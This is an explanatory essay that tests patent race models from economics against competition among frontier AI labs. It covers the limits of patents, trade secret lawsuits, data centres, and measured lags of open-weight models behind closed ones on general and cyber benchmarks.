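# Where patent race models fail to describe competition in frontier AI

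## What does a patent race model assume?

In economics, a patent race is a model of firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm spends money on research, the first to succeed wins a prize protected by a patent, and the others get nothing. Economists built the standard versions around 1980 to study the old question of how market structure affects invention. They wanted to know whether many competing firms would make an invention sooner than a few would, and whether they would spend too much on it.

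Patent race models assume a patent, a finish line and one winner, and their predictions about who spends what depend on all three. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, looks like a natural case for this kind of theory. A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, spend heavily to be first with the next model, and their executives and critics alike speak of a race.

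### The basic formula

The usual starting point is Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*. There are several identical firms. Firm $i$ decides once, at the start, how much money $x_i$ to put into research. The money buys a hazard rate, $h(x_i)$, which is the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the discovery, given that it has not made it yet. A hazard rate of 0.5 a year comes to about one chance in 730 on any given day. More money buys a higher hazard rate, though beyond some point each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The first firm to succeed wins $V$, the value at that moment of all the profit the invention will bring. Firm $i$'s expected profit is then

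$$\frac{V\,h(x_i)}{r+\sum_j h(x_j)} - x_i$$

where $r$ is the discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth for each year one has to wait for it) and the sum runs over all the firms, including firm $i$.

The fraction is easy to derive. Write $H$ for the sum of the hazard rates. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time $t$ is $e^{-Ht}$. In the next short interval $dt$, firm $i$ succeeds with chance $h(x_i)\,dt$, and a prize that arrives at time $t$ is worth $Ve^{-rt}$ today. Multiply these together, add them up over all future dates, and the result is $V h(x_i)/(r+H)$. The research money is gone whatever happens, so $x_i$ comes off at the end. (Loury's own notation differs a little: there $V$ is a yearly flow of profit, worth $V/r$ in total. The version above, with $V$ as a lump, follows Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis that reviews the early models.)

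In the same model, the expected time until a firm succeeds is $1/H$, and the probability that firm $i$ succeeds first is $h(x_i)/H$.

Suppose two firms each have a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, and the discount rate is 0.1. The hazard rates sum to 1, so the first discovery comes after one year on average, and each firm is equally likely to make it. Each would expect half the prize without discounting. With discounting, each expects $0.5V/1.1$, or about $0.45V$, before costs. The 0.5 and the 0.1 are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured either for a real lab.

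In the model, there is a 37% chance that neither firm has found anything after a year. The expected wait would then still be one year, because the year of research has brought neither firm any closer to a discovery.

### Why rivals can spend too much

If only one of those two firms existed, it would wait two years on average and expect $0.83V$ before costs. With both firms in the race, they expect $0.91V$ between them. The second firm therefore adds about $0.08V$, by bringing the invention forward a year on average, but it expects $0.45V$ for itself. The other five-sixths of its expected prize comes from reducing its rival's. A firm that considers only its own profit would pay up to $0.45V$ for a laboratory that adds $0.08V$ to the total.

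Loury proves that when the number of firms is fixed, each invests more than is best for the firms as a group, because it ignores how its own speed reduces the others' chances. He also proves that if a laboratory must reach a certain size to work efficiently, too many firms enter, and entry continues until competition eliminates expected profit. Finally, he finds that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the invention arrives sooner because more firms are looking for it.

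The size of the waste depends on what a hazard rate costs. Vickers often uses a cost function in which a hazard rate of $h$ costs $h^2/2$ times the prize $V$, so a rate of 0.5 costs an eighth of $V$. With that cost paid at the start, two independent firms each choose a rate very close to 0.5 and expect about $0.33V$ after costs. If they could bind each other to a joint plan, they would each choose 0.26, expect to wait almost two years instead of one, and expect $0.39V$ apiece. Without the joint plan, each firm spends nearly four times as much as the plan requires.

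Loury's conclusion that patent races are wasteful assumes that the prize is worth the same to society as to its winner. Inventions are often worth far more to customers than the inventor manages to charge, and then a race that is too fast by Loury's accounting may be about right, or even too slow. The result that rivals overspend holds for the firms' joint profit, but applying it to the public good requires this extra assumption, which people who cite the result tend to leave out.

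A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980) replied with a paper under the same main title, *Market Structure and Innovation*, that changed one assumption. In Loury's model a firm pays for all its research at the start. In Lee and Wilde's it pays a small fixed cost and then a running cost until some firm wins. This reverses Loury's finding about how firms respond to rivals, so that each firm now works at a higher rate when it has more of them. More rivals shorten the race, so the firm expects to pay the running cost for less time and a higher rate becomes worthwhile. Firms overspend in both models, but the finding about laboratory size also reverses. Loury's firms run laboratories too small to be efficient, while Lee and Wilde's run theirs past the efficient size.

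The table gives both cases, calculated from the formulas with the same invented discount rate and cost function as before. In the running-cost case, the firm pays $h^2/2$ of the prize per year.

| Number of firms | Paid at the start: hazard rate of each firm | Expected wait (years) | Spending per firm | Paid yearly: hazard rate of each firm | Expected wait (years) | Expected spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
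| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.12V | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.16V |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.11V | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.13V |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.09V | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.10V |

The hazard rates move in opposite directions, as one would expect from the two papers. But expected spending per firm falls in both columns, because the higher yearly rate lasts for a much shorter time. Vickers, crediting the economist Jennifer Reinganum, warns that a lump sum and a yearly rate are different things, so it is misleading to say flatly that the papers contradict each other. He is still unhappy that the two models give different results with no obvious way to choose between them. He tries a hybrid, in which the firm buys equipment at the start and pays researchers as it goes, and finds that extra rivals can raise or lower either kind of spending. AI labs spend in both ways, committing money to data centres years ahead and paying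 salaries by the month, so it would be unwise to apply either paper's prediction about rivalry to them without checking which kind of spending it concerns.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, compare the speed of research, the number of laboratories and the risks they take in a market with what a planner would choose. Competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond the best level for society, while competition in selling existing products lowers innovation relative to a monopoly. The market may also produce research that is too fast and takes too few risks, where "risk" means the chance that a project fails, not danger to the public. Vickers explains their simplifying assumption that each firm ignores its own effect on the industry's total hazard rate, much as a small farmer ignores his effect on the price of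 wheat. With free entry, every laboratory then works at the socially efficient rate, but the market may have too many laboratories or too few. Of the three papers, this one gives the least support to the claim that races always waste money, because it finds only that competition may produce too much innovation.

### Races in which a firm can be ahead

In all the models so far, last year's research has no effect on this year's chance of discovery, so no firm can be ahead. Vickers remarks that they are not, properly speaking, models of races, because in a race past effort matters.

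*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) brings past research back into the model. In its simplest case, a firm's hazard rate rises with its accumulated experience, which is just time spent on research. If one firm alone could make a profit but two firms racing to the end would both expect a loss, the follower drops out at once, even if the leader's head start is tiny.

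The argument works backwards from later in the race. If both firms kept investing, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to profit from continuing even against an active rival. From then on it would never quit, and the follower, still facing a loss, would have to. Both firms can work this out on the first day, so the follower never invests. Discovery is random, so the follower might well have won if it had invested, but it stays out because it could never have become the favourite.

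The result that a tiny head start is decisive no longer holds if a follower can jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues model research in two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design, and let the firm that is behind finish the first stage before the leader. Depending on the model's parameters, the follower quits at the start, stays until a cut-off date, or stays unless the leader finishes the first stage by a certain time. A delay in observing a rival's spending has a similar effect because the follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, a tiny head start becomes decisive again. So a lead of a few months matters very little or almost settles the race, depending on whether a lab that is behind can jump ahead.

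*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models a race without randomness. Two players move towards a finish line in a series of steps, each responding to the other. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect the rival has on it is limited to the first stage. Which player wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it has to go. When progress is certain, a clear advantage can therefore decide the outcome before much of a race takes place.

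In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), progress is random and firms respond to each other's positions. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort increases as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race between two firms, where the leader does research more intensively and both speed up if the follower draws level. The prediction that firms spend more on research when the race is close is probably the most useful thing the multistage models offer anyone thinking about AI, but it depends on firms being able to see how close the race is.

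### What a frontier lab does

The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, which makes Grok. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the Chinese companies that build competing models. Some of these companies are young and depend on AI revenue and investors' money. Google, Meta and Alibaba are large corporations that can fund AI with money from their other businesses.

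An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To make one, a lab runs vast amounts of text, code and images through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. People or automatic tests then score the model's answers, and the lab adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. This second round of training turns a text predictor into a model that can follow instructions or write working software. Researchers run many smaller experiments beforehand to decide how to build and train the model. All of this work uses compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on.

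The lab then sells access to the model. Consumers and companies subscribe to an assistant, and software developers pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes for their programs. Each answer also uses compute, so a popular model keeps costing money after its training ends. Most labs keep the weights of their best models on their own or their partners' machines. Others release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Even when a lab keeps its weights private, customers see the model's outputs, and a rival can train its own model on them to gain some of the same abilities. This is called distillation. By the time a model is on sale, the lab is usually already developing its successor.

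### The assumptions

Calling competition in frontier AI a patent race means accepting nine assumptions, some visible in the model's formula and others in the accompanying description.

1. The prize is protected. The winner collects all of $V$ because a patent, or something equally strong, keeps other firms out. Without protection $V$ shrinks to whatever profit a lab can make before others catch up.

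2. Nobody imitates. Losers get zero in the formula, and they would not if they could copy the winner. Reinganum's version does allow free and immediate imitation, with some payoff for the losers, and Vickers leaves that feature out to keep the models comparable. Fudenberg and colleagues concede that patents do not generally prevent imitation, and ask only that being first should pay distinctly better than being second.

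3. Firms race with research effort. Money goes in as $x$ and comes out as a chance of discovery, on the same terms for every firm. Nothing in $h(x)$ allows for one competitor owning the chips that another has to rent, or for a shortage of chips that no amount of money can fix this year.

4. Discovery is random, and each firm's luck is independent of the others'. If labs try similar methods on similar hardware, they may succeed or fail together. Vickers works out what happens as firms' luck becomes more correlated: the number of active competitors falls, and effort rises under some conditions but not all. With perfect correlation the race behaves much like one without chance in it.

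5. There is a finish line. One discovery ends the spending and fixes everybody's payoff. A model release does neither, and in the final chapter of his thesis Vickers himself turns to a sequence of races in which each result affects the next.

6. There is a single winner. Vickers borrows from Dasgupta a distinction between tournaments, which have winners and losers, and research competition in which each firm's costs simply fall as it does more research. Patent races are tournaments. A market in which several labs sell good models at once looks more like the other kind, at least from a distance.

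7. Haste does no harm. Going faster costs money and has no other drawback. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, drop this assumption and let each advance in the leading technology raise the risk of a disaster that permanently ends every firm's profits, including those of the firm that stayed behind.

8. Firms know their rivals. Each knows how many competitors there are and what the prize is worth, and in equilibrium its guess about their combined hazard rate is correct. The delays in Fudenberg and colleagues' model show how much can turn on this.

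9. Profit is the only motive. A firm that loses gets zero whoever beats it, and has no view on how the winner will use the invention. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would call for a pause, given certainty that all his rivals would join it. "I think so," he said, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that it would be "better for the world". That sounds like a motive other than profit, and it may be one. But the two profit-seeking firms in the worked example would also welcome a slowdown that bound them both, since each would expect $0.39V$ instead of $0.33V$.

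## What protects a lead in frontier AI if patents do not?

The winner of a patent race gets a patent, which usually lasts twenty years from filing. In exchange, the winner has to publish how the invention works. Frontier labs do hold patents, but these disclose very little of what puts one lab ahead of another.

### Why patents protect so little

US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and much of the research behind AI models is mathematics. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 working paper on competition in generative AI, that a good deal of this research may therefore not be patentable. Some of it can be patented, and Google holds a patent on compressing neural networks. But Google researchers also described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in a free paper in 2017, and Google's rivals have built on it since.

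If a method does qualify for a patent, the lab must publish it to get one, and rivals who read the patent may find a variation it does not cover. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, surveyed managers of American manufacturing research laboratories about the latest invention they had decided not to patent. The reason they gave most often was that competitors could legally invent around a patent. For 24%, the main reason was the information they would have to disclose.

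Enforcing a patent is even harder. Cohen and colleagues found that patents protected new processes less well than new products, and they attributed this to the difficulty of detecting infringement when a process is out of public view. A researcher at a chemical company told them that if a process is difficult to police, "we'll take a second look before patenting". AI training is similarly hard to police because it happens on the rival's own machines, and customers see the model's answers but not the method behind them. A lab would normally need a leak or a court order to find out whether a rival had used its technique.

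Patent offices are also slow compared with AI development. Applications stay hidden for about eighteen months after filing, according to PatentVest, a company that sells patent analysis, and a lab cannot sue until the office grants the patent. By then the lab may have stopped using the method itself. This delay weakens the objection about disclosure, because a rival who reads about a method eighteen months late may have little use for it, but in that case the patent is of little use to its owner either. Azoulay and colleagues compare such patents to lottery tickets, which a firm may sensibly buy even if it expects little from them.

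### What the labs patent

*OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a review on the intellectual property blog IPKat, reports that by August 2024 OpenAI had spent two years filing applications on the main uses of ChatGPT. The applications describe the models' architecture and training only in broad terms. PatentVest reports that Anthropic owns about seventeen patent families (a family is a group of filings on one invention) but filed only about one of them itself, for an agent that operates a computer. It acquired nearly all the others, and the oldest come from IBM and predate Anthropic. Such counts leave out the last eighteen months of filings, so the labs may hold more than the counts include. The visible filings mostly concern products, and a lab can at least see whether a rival's product has the same feature.

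In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI also pledges "to only use our patents defensively", as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against it, help someone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The statement does not define harm, and a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers arguably harms it. Crouch (2024), who writes about patent law, suspects that the pledge may be more public relations than commitment. Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025), in *OpenAI's patent pledge*, point out that traditional pledges do not depend on the other party's behaviour in this way, and they examine whether OpenAI could revoke its pledge.

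When OpenAI's patent pledge appeared in October 2024, lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the company might be preparing for lawsuits, including suits from firms that exist to assert patents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024) notes that OpenAI can still countersue anyone who sues it. Companies have long used patents this way. Cohen and colleagues found that makers of complex products, such as telecommunications equipment and semiconductors, often patent to force rivals into negotiations. Patents held for this purpose help a lab keep selling its own models, but they do not keep competitors out of the market.

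### How firms profit without patents

Most industries have never relied mainly on patents. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of his 1986 article, Teece asks why inventors often lose the profit to others. One of his examples is the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. EMI lost its US lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while companies that entered later kept making money.

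Teece's explanation begins with how easy a technology is to protect. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is easy to protect, but the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, is almost impossible to protect. When protection is weak, profit depends on complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the invention, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. An inventor can hire generic assets, like ordinary factory equipment, on reasonable terms, but the owners of assets specialised to the innovation can demand a large share of the profit. Teece adds that complementary assets matter little while firms are still trying out different designs, and become decisive once the market settles on one design and competition shifts towards price.

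Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked senior research managers how well patents and other means protected the advantage from a new process or product. The 650 respondents, from 130 lines of business, rated each means from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The table gives the average scores.

| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
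|---|---|---|
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

On a seven-point scale of effectiveness, drug companies rated product patents 6.5 and computer makers rated them 3.4. Levin and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because anyone can check whether two molecules are identical, while showing that parts of two complicated systems do the same work in the same way is much harder. AI models are more like complicated systems than molecules.

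Cohen and colleagues ran their survey in 1994, eleven years after Levin's, and received 1,478 responses. They asked what percentage of innovations each method had protected. For products, secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50% and patents came last. For processes, secrecy was clearly first. In the 33 comparable industries, secrecy had never ranked first or second for products in Levin's survey, but it did so in 24 of them in 1994. Cohen and colleagues do not know why secrecy rose. Large firms also rated product patents higher than before, though the gain was smaller. Japanese managers who were asked the same questions at about the same time rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods, so the ranking may depend partly on national law or habit.

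Both surveys record the opinions of manufacturing managers, decades before commercial chatbots, so they can only suggest where an AI lab's protection might come from. Managers thought secrecy worked better for processes than for products, because a firm has to put its product into customers' hands. A lab that keeps its weights private sells only the model's answers, so it can keep the model itself secret too.

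### Secrecy and craft

Labs keep many details of their models secret. Azoulay and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but for its successor, GPT-4, they have only an outside estimate of over a trillion. They also cite Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in 2023 scored ten leading models on a hundred indicators of what their developers disclosed. The top score was 54% and the median 37%, and the two highest scorers were models with open weights. These scores cover a single year, so they don't show whether labs are becoming more secretive.

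Some of what a lab knows would be hard to publish even if it tried. Azoulay and colleagues describe training as partly a craft: experienced people develop a feel for which data, architecture and settings will work, and find the rest by trial and error. They compare it to genetic engineering, where for many years newcomers had to learn the techniques by working alongside the pioneers. Their interim conclusion is that leading firms are well protected, mostly by secrecy and craft and hardly at all by patents.

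This can still be consistent with the paper's main claim, that neither intellectual property nor secrecy is likely to keep new firms out for long, if the protection is strong now but weakens over time. Azoulay and colleagues expect it to weaken as AI engineers become less scarce and move between companies, taking what they know with them. Whether a lab can stop this depends largely on trade secret law.

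### Trade secrets in court

A trade secret is information that has value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep hidden. It has no expiry date, but the owner has no claim against a rival who discovers it independently. If two labs find the same training method, both may use it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company is liable if it wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses someone else's secret.

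In California, where many of the labs are based, these rules leave engineers very free to move. The state voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. It also rejects the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", as Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* explains. That doctrine, which some other states accept, lets a company argue that a former employee in a similar job is bound to use its secrets. A company in California has to show that someone actually used them.

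xAI ran into this when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and xAI accused two of them of taking source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. She let xAI try again but refused it a six-month pause to look for evidence.

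xAI's last complaint relied on a single event, a recruiting presentation to OpenAI in which a former engineer, Xuechen Li, allegedly disclosed training techniques for xAI's Grok 4 model. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains why this failed too. xAI had not shown that OpenAI's staff knew they were hearing trade secrets, and Lin held that a company must take some active step to legally acquire a secret, not just passively receive it. She also found that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). On 15 June 2026 she dismissed the case for good, calling it "futile" to continue, as Reuters reported in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees.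 xAI has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

Lin ruled on what xAI had alleged, so no court has decided what OpenAI's engineers learned from their new colleagues. A suit with better evidence might go differently. Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026 over hardware secrets, and its complaint, as Mondaq describes it, includes the kind of detail that xAI's lacked. Apple alleges that a former engineer exploited a software bug to download files after he had left, and that an OpenAI executive told candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. These are only allegations, and OpenAI can also cite a 2020 case that Apple won, in which the court held that a former employee may use their own knowledge for a new employer.

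Companies filed 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the Act took effect in 2016. But if Lin's reasoning survives the appeal, these suits will mostly protect files, code and prototypes. A training method that an engineer remembers is much harder to protect, and it may be what the new employer most wants.

### Weights and terms of service

Teece observes that written knowledge is more exposed to industrial espionage than know-how that people have never put into words. Model weights are an extreme case because they are a file. Someone who stole them could run and modify the model without training it again. Azoulay and colleagues note that without the weights, others need the original training data or a great deal of computing power to do the same. Good security therefore protects a lab's largest investment, but only one model at a time, and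 a stolen model loses value when better ones come out. A thief would also not learn how the model was made, and would still need chips to run it.

Security does not prevent distillation, which needs only the model's outputs, but a lab's terms of service can forbid customers to train competing models on those outputs. In Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, Ghosh, who directs the university's intellectual property institute, says that OpenAI's patent pledge leaves the company's terms of service enforceable as contracts and its copyright and trade secret rights intact. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and to enforce it a lab must notice the violation, identify the customer, and find a court with jurisdiction over them. That is difficult if the customer is in another country and using a false name.

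### Data centres and customers

Azoulay and colleagues think lasting protection comes from complementary assets. They list six: the computing equipment for training, the capacity to run models for customers, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, large stocks of non-public data, and the data that users generate, which improves a model and so attracts more users. To show the scale of the equipment, they cite Meta's plan to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. Even if Meta published its model weights, it would still control the equipment for training the next version. They expect a few large companies to dominate as a result.

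A leaked internal Google memo from May 2023, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", predicted that open-source developers would overtake the big labs because adapting open models was becoming so cheap. According to a more recent Mozilla report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, open models account for about a third of the world's AI use but only about 4% of the revenue. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and part of the gap must come from people who run them on their own machines and pay no lab. But if the figures are roughly accurate, the memo was half right, because open developers have won a large share of the use and very little of the revenue.

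The argument that data centres protect a lead has a weakness under Teece's own categories. Chips are closer to generic assets than specialised ones, since the same hardware can train any lab's model and cloud companies rent it out. In his framework, owners of generic assets do not usually capture the inventor's profit, because the inventor can rent them from someone else. Data centres can therefore protect a lead only while they are scarce. The most advanced chips have been scarce, but the shortage may end. The data that users generate and an established route to customers are harder to rent.

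Customers and distribution can protect a lead long after competitors learn the technology. Azoulay and colleagues point to synthetic insulin, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate more than two decades after the formulation patents expired. They also say Google search kept its position although competitors understood the technology well. Both examples are successes, however, and they do not count the companies that had customers and distribution but lost anyway.

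The table shows what each method protects and for how long. No one has measured these durations for AI, and the entries are judgements based on the cases above.

| Means | What it protects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Visible product features, and the ability to countersue | Up to twenty years, if the feature stays in use |
| Secrecy and craft | The training method | Until rivals rediscover it or hire people who know it |
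| Trade secret law | Files, code and prototypes | No fixed limit, but only against theft that the owner can prove |
| Security of weights | One trained model | Until theft, or until better models replace it |
| Terms of service | The model's outputs | As long as the lab can identify and sue those who break them |
| Data centres | Revenue, and the capacity to train the next model | While chips and electricity are scarce |
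| Customers and distribution | Revenue | Possibly decades, as with insulin |

In the patent race formula, every firm competes for the same prize, $V$. But if profit depends on assets that a firm owned before the discovery, the same advance is worth more to Google, which has its own data centres and billions of users, than to a young lab that rents its chips. Coming second is also worth something, though the formula gives losing firms a payoff of zero. EMI won its race, but most of the profit went to companies that had lost it.

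## How quickly can rivals copy a frontier model?

EMI lost its lead in CAT scanners within six years, while frontier labs lose theirs in months. The number of months depends on who is catching up and how researchers measure the lag. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the lab keeps private, because release dates are public and anyone can test both. The lags they find reflect everything a follower did to catch up, including copying the leader and doing its own research.

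### The lag on general benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it estimates an average gap of four months and 8 points, which is about the difference in score between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

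For each day in the period, the calculation takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The time since that date is that day's lag, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags.

Much of the result depends on the word "significantly". The scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples, so it can pass even if it is probably a little worse. If the best estimate of its score had to be strictly higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

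Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scores 153.5, with a range of 151 to 161. On the best estimates, Moonshot had not caught up with Google's five-month-old model, but the ranges overlap so much that it may have.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simpler method and a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. He counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. On this measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175.

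The shortest recent lag is that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when somebody does. It is therefore lowest on release day, whereas Epoch's average includes the days between releases.

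Both methods start from the open-weight model and look back. A lab's lead time is the wait between its own release and the first rival model to match it, which can be much longer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by Raschka's count when it came out in 2024. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, finds that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4. The two figures can both be right, even apart from the different tests, because Raschka counts from the first closed model to reach Llama's score, which was much newer than GPT-4.

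The same thing happens in Epoch's scores. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April. That lag was more than eight months, but the average on the same index was four months.

### The lag on hacking tasks

Governments are especially interested in how fast hacking ability spreads, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, with older closed models on two kinds of test.

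One test is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The other test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline estimate of a four to seven month lag comes from these two comparisons. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

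AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it can't follow a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The comparison models predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. The narrower gap therefore does not show that open-weight models will soon repeat those jumps.

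Other estimates fall within AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis of October 2026, found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open-weight models follow the same path one doubling later, they can complete tasks about half as long as the leading models can.

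A short lag can hide a large difference in ability when the leaders are moving fast. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), measures the time lag and the gap in general ability separately. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60.

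The table also includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Test | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Best available, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release | Raschka |
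| General index | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly | Best available, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

### Why a benchmark lag can be wrong

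Followers have more reason than leaders to train their models towards well-known public tests, since a good score is the quickest way to attract attention. *How far behind are open models*, by the group that runs WeirdML, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions the labs have not seen. The private benchmarks showed the same trend, but the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large. Closed labs also hold back some of their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so an index cannot record when those models reached a given score.

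Other errors make the lag look too long. Private testers often run open-weight models through an outside hosting company to keep their questions secret, and the host may run the model less well than its developer would. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. These effects are probably smaller than the difference between public and private tests, so the true lag on general ability is probably longer than three or four months.

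A customer may care less about the lag than about whether a cheap model is good enough for the job. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on research by the analyst firm RedMonk, takes the closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for "good enough". RedMonk thinks open-weight models reached it by April 2026, or by July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused in January 2025. That must be an exaggeration, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If so, the lag that matters commercially has shortened more than the benchmarks suggest.

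### How distillation works

Distillation uses a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. The student has normally had a first round of training, so it can already write fluent text. Its developer asks the teacher a large number of questions and records the answers, preferably with the working. The developer throws out bad answers, which is easy in mathematics because a program can check the result, then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time.

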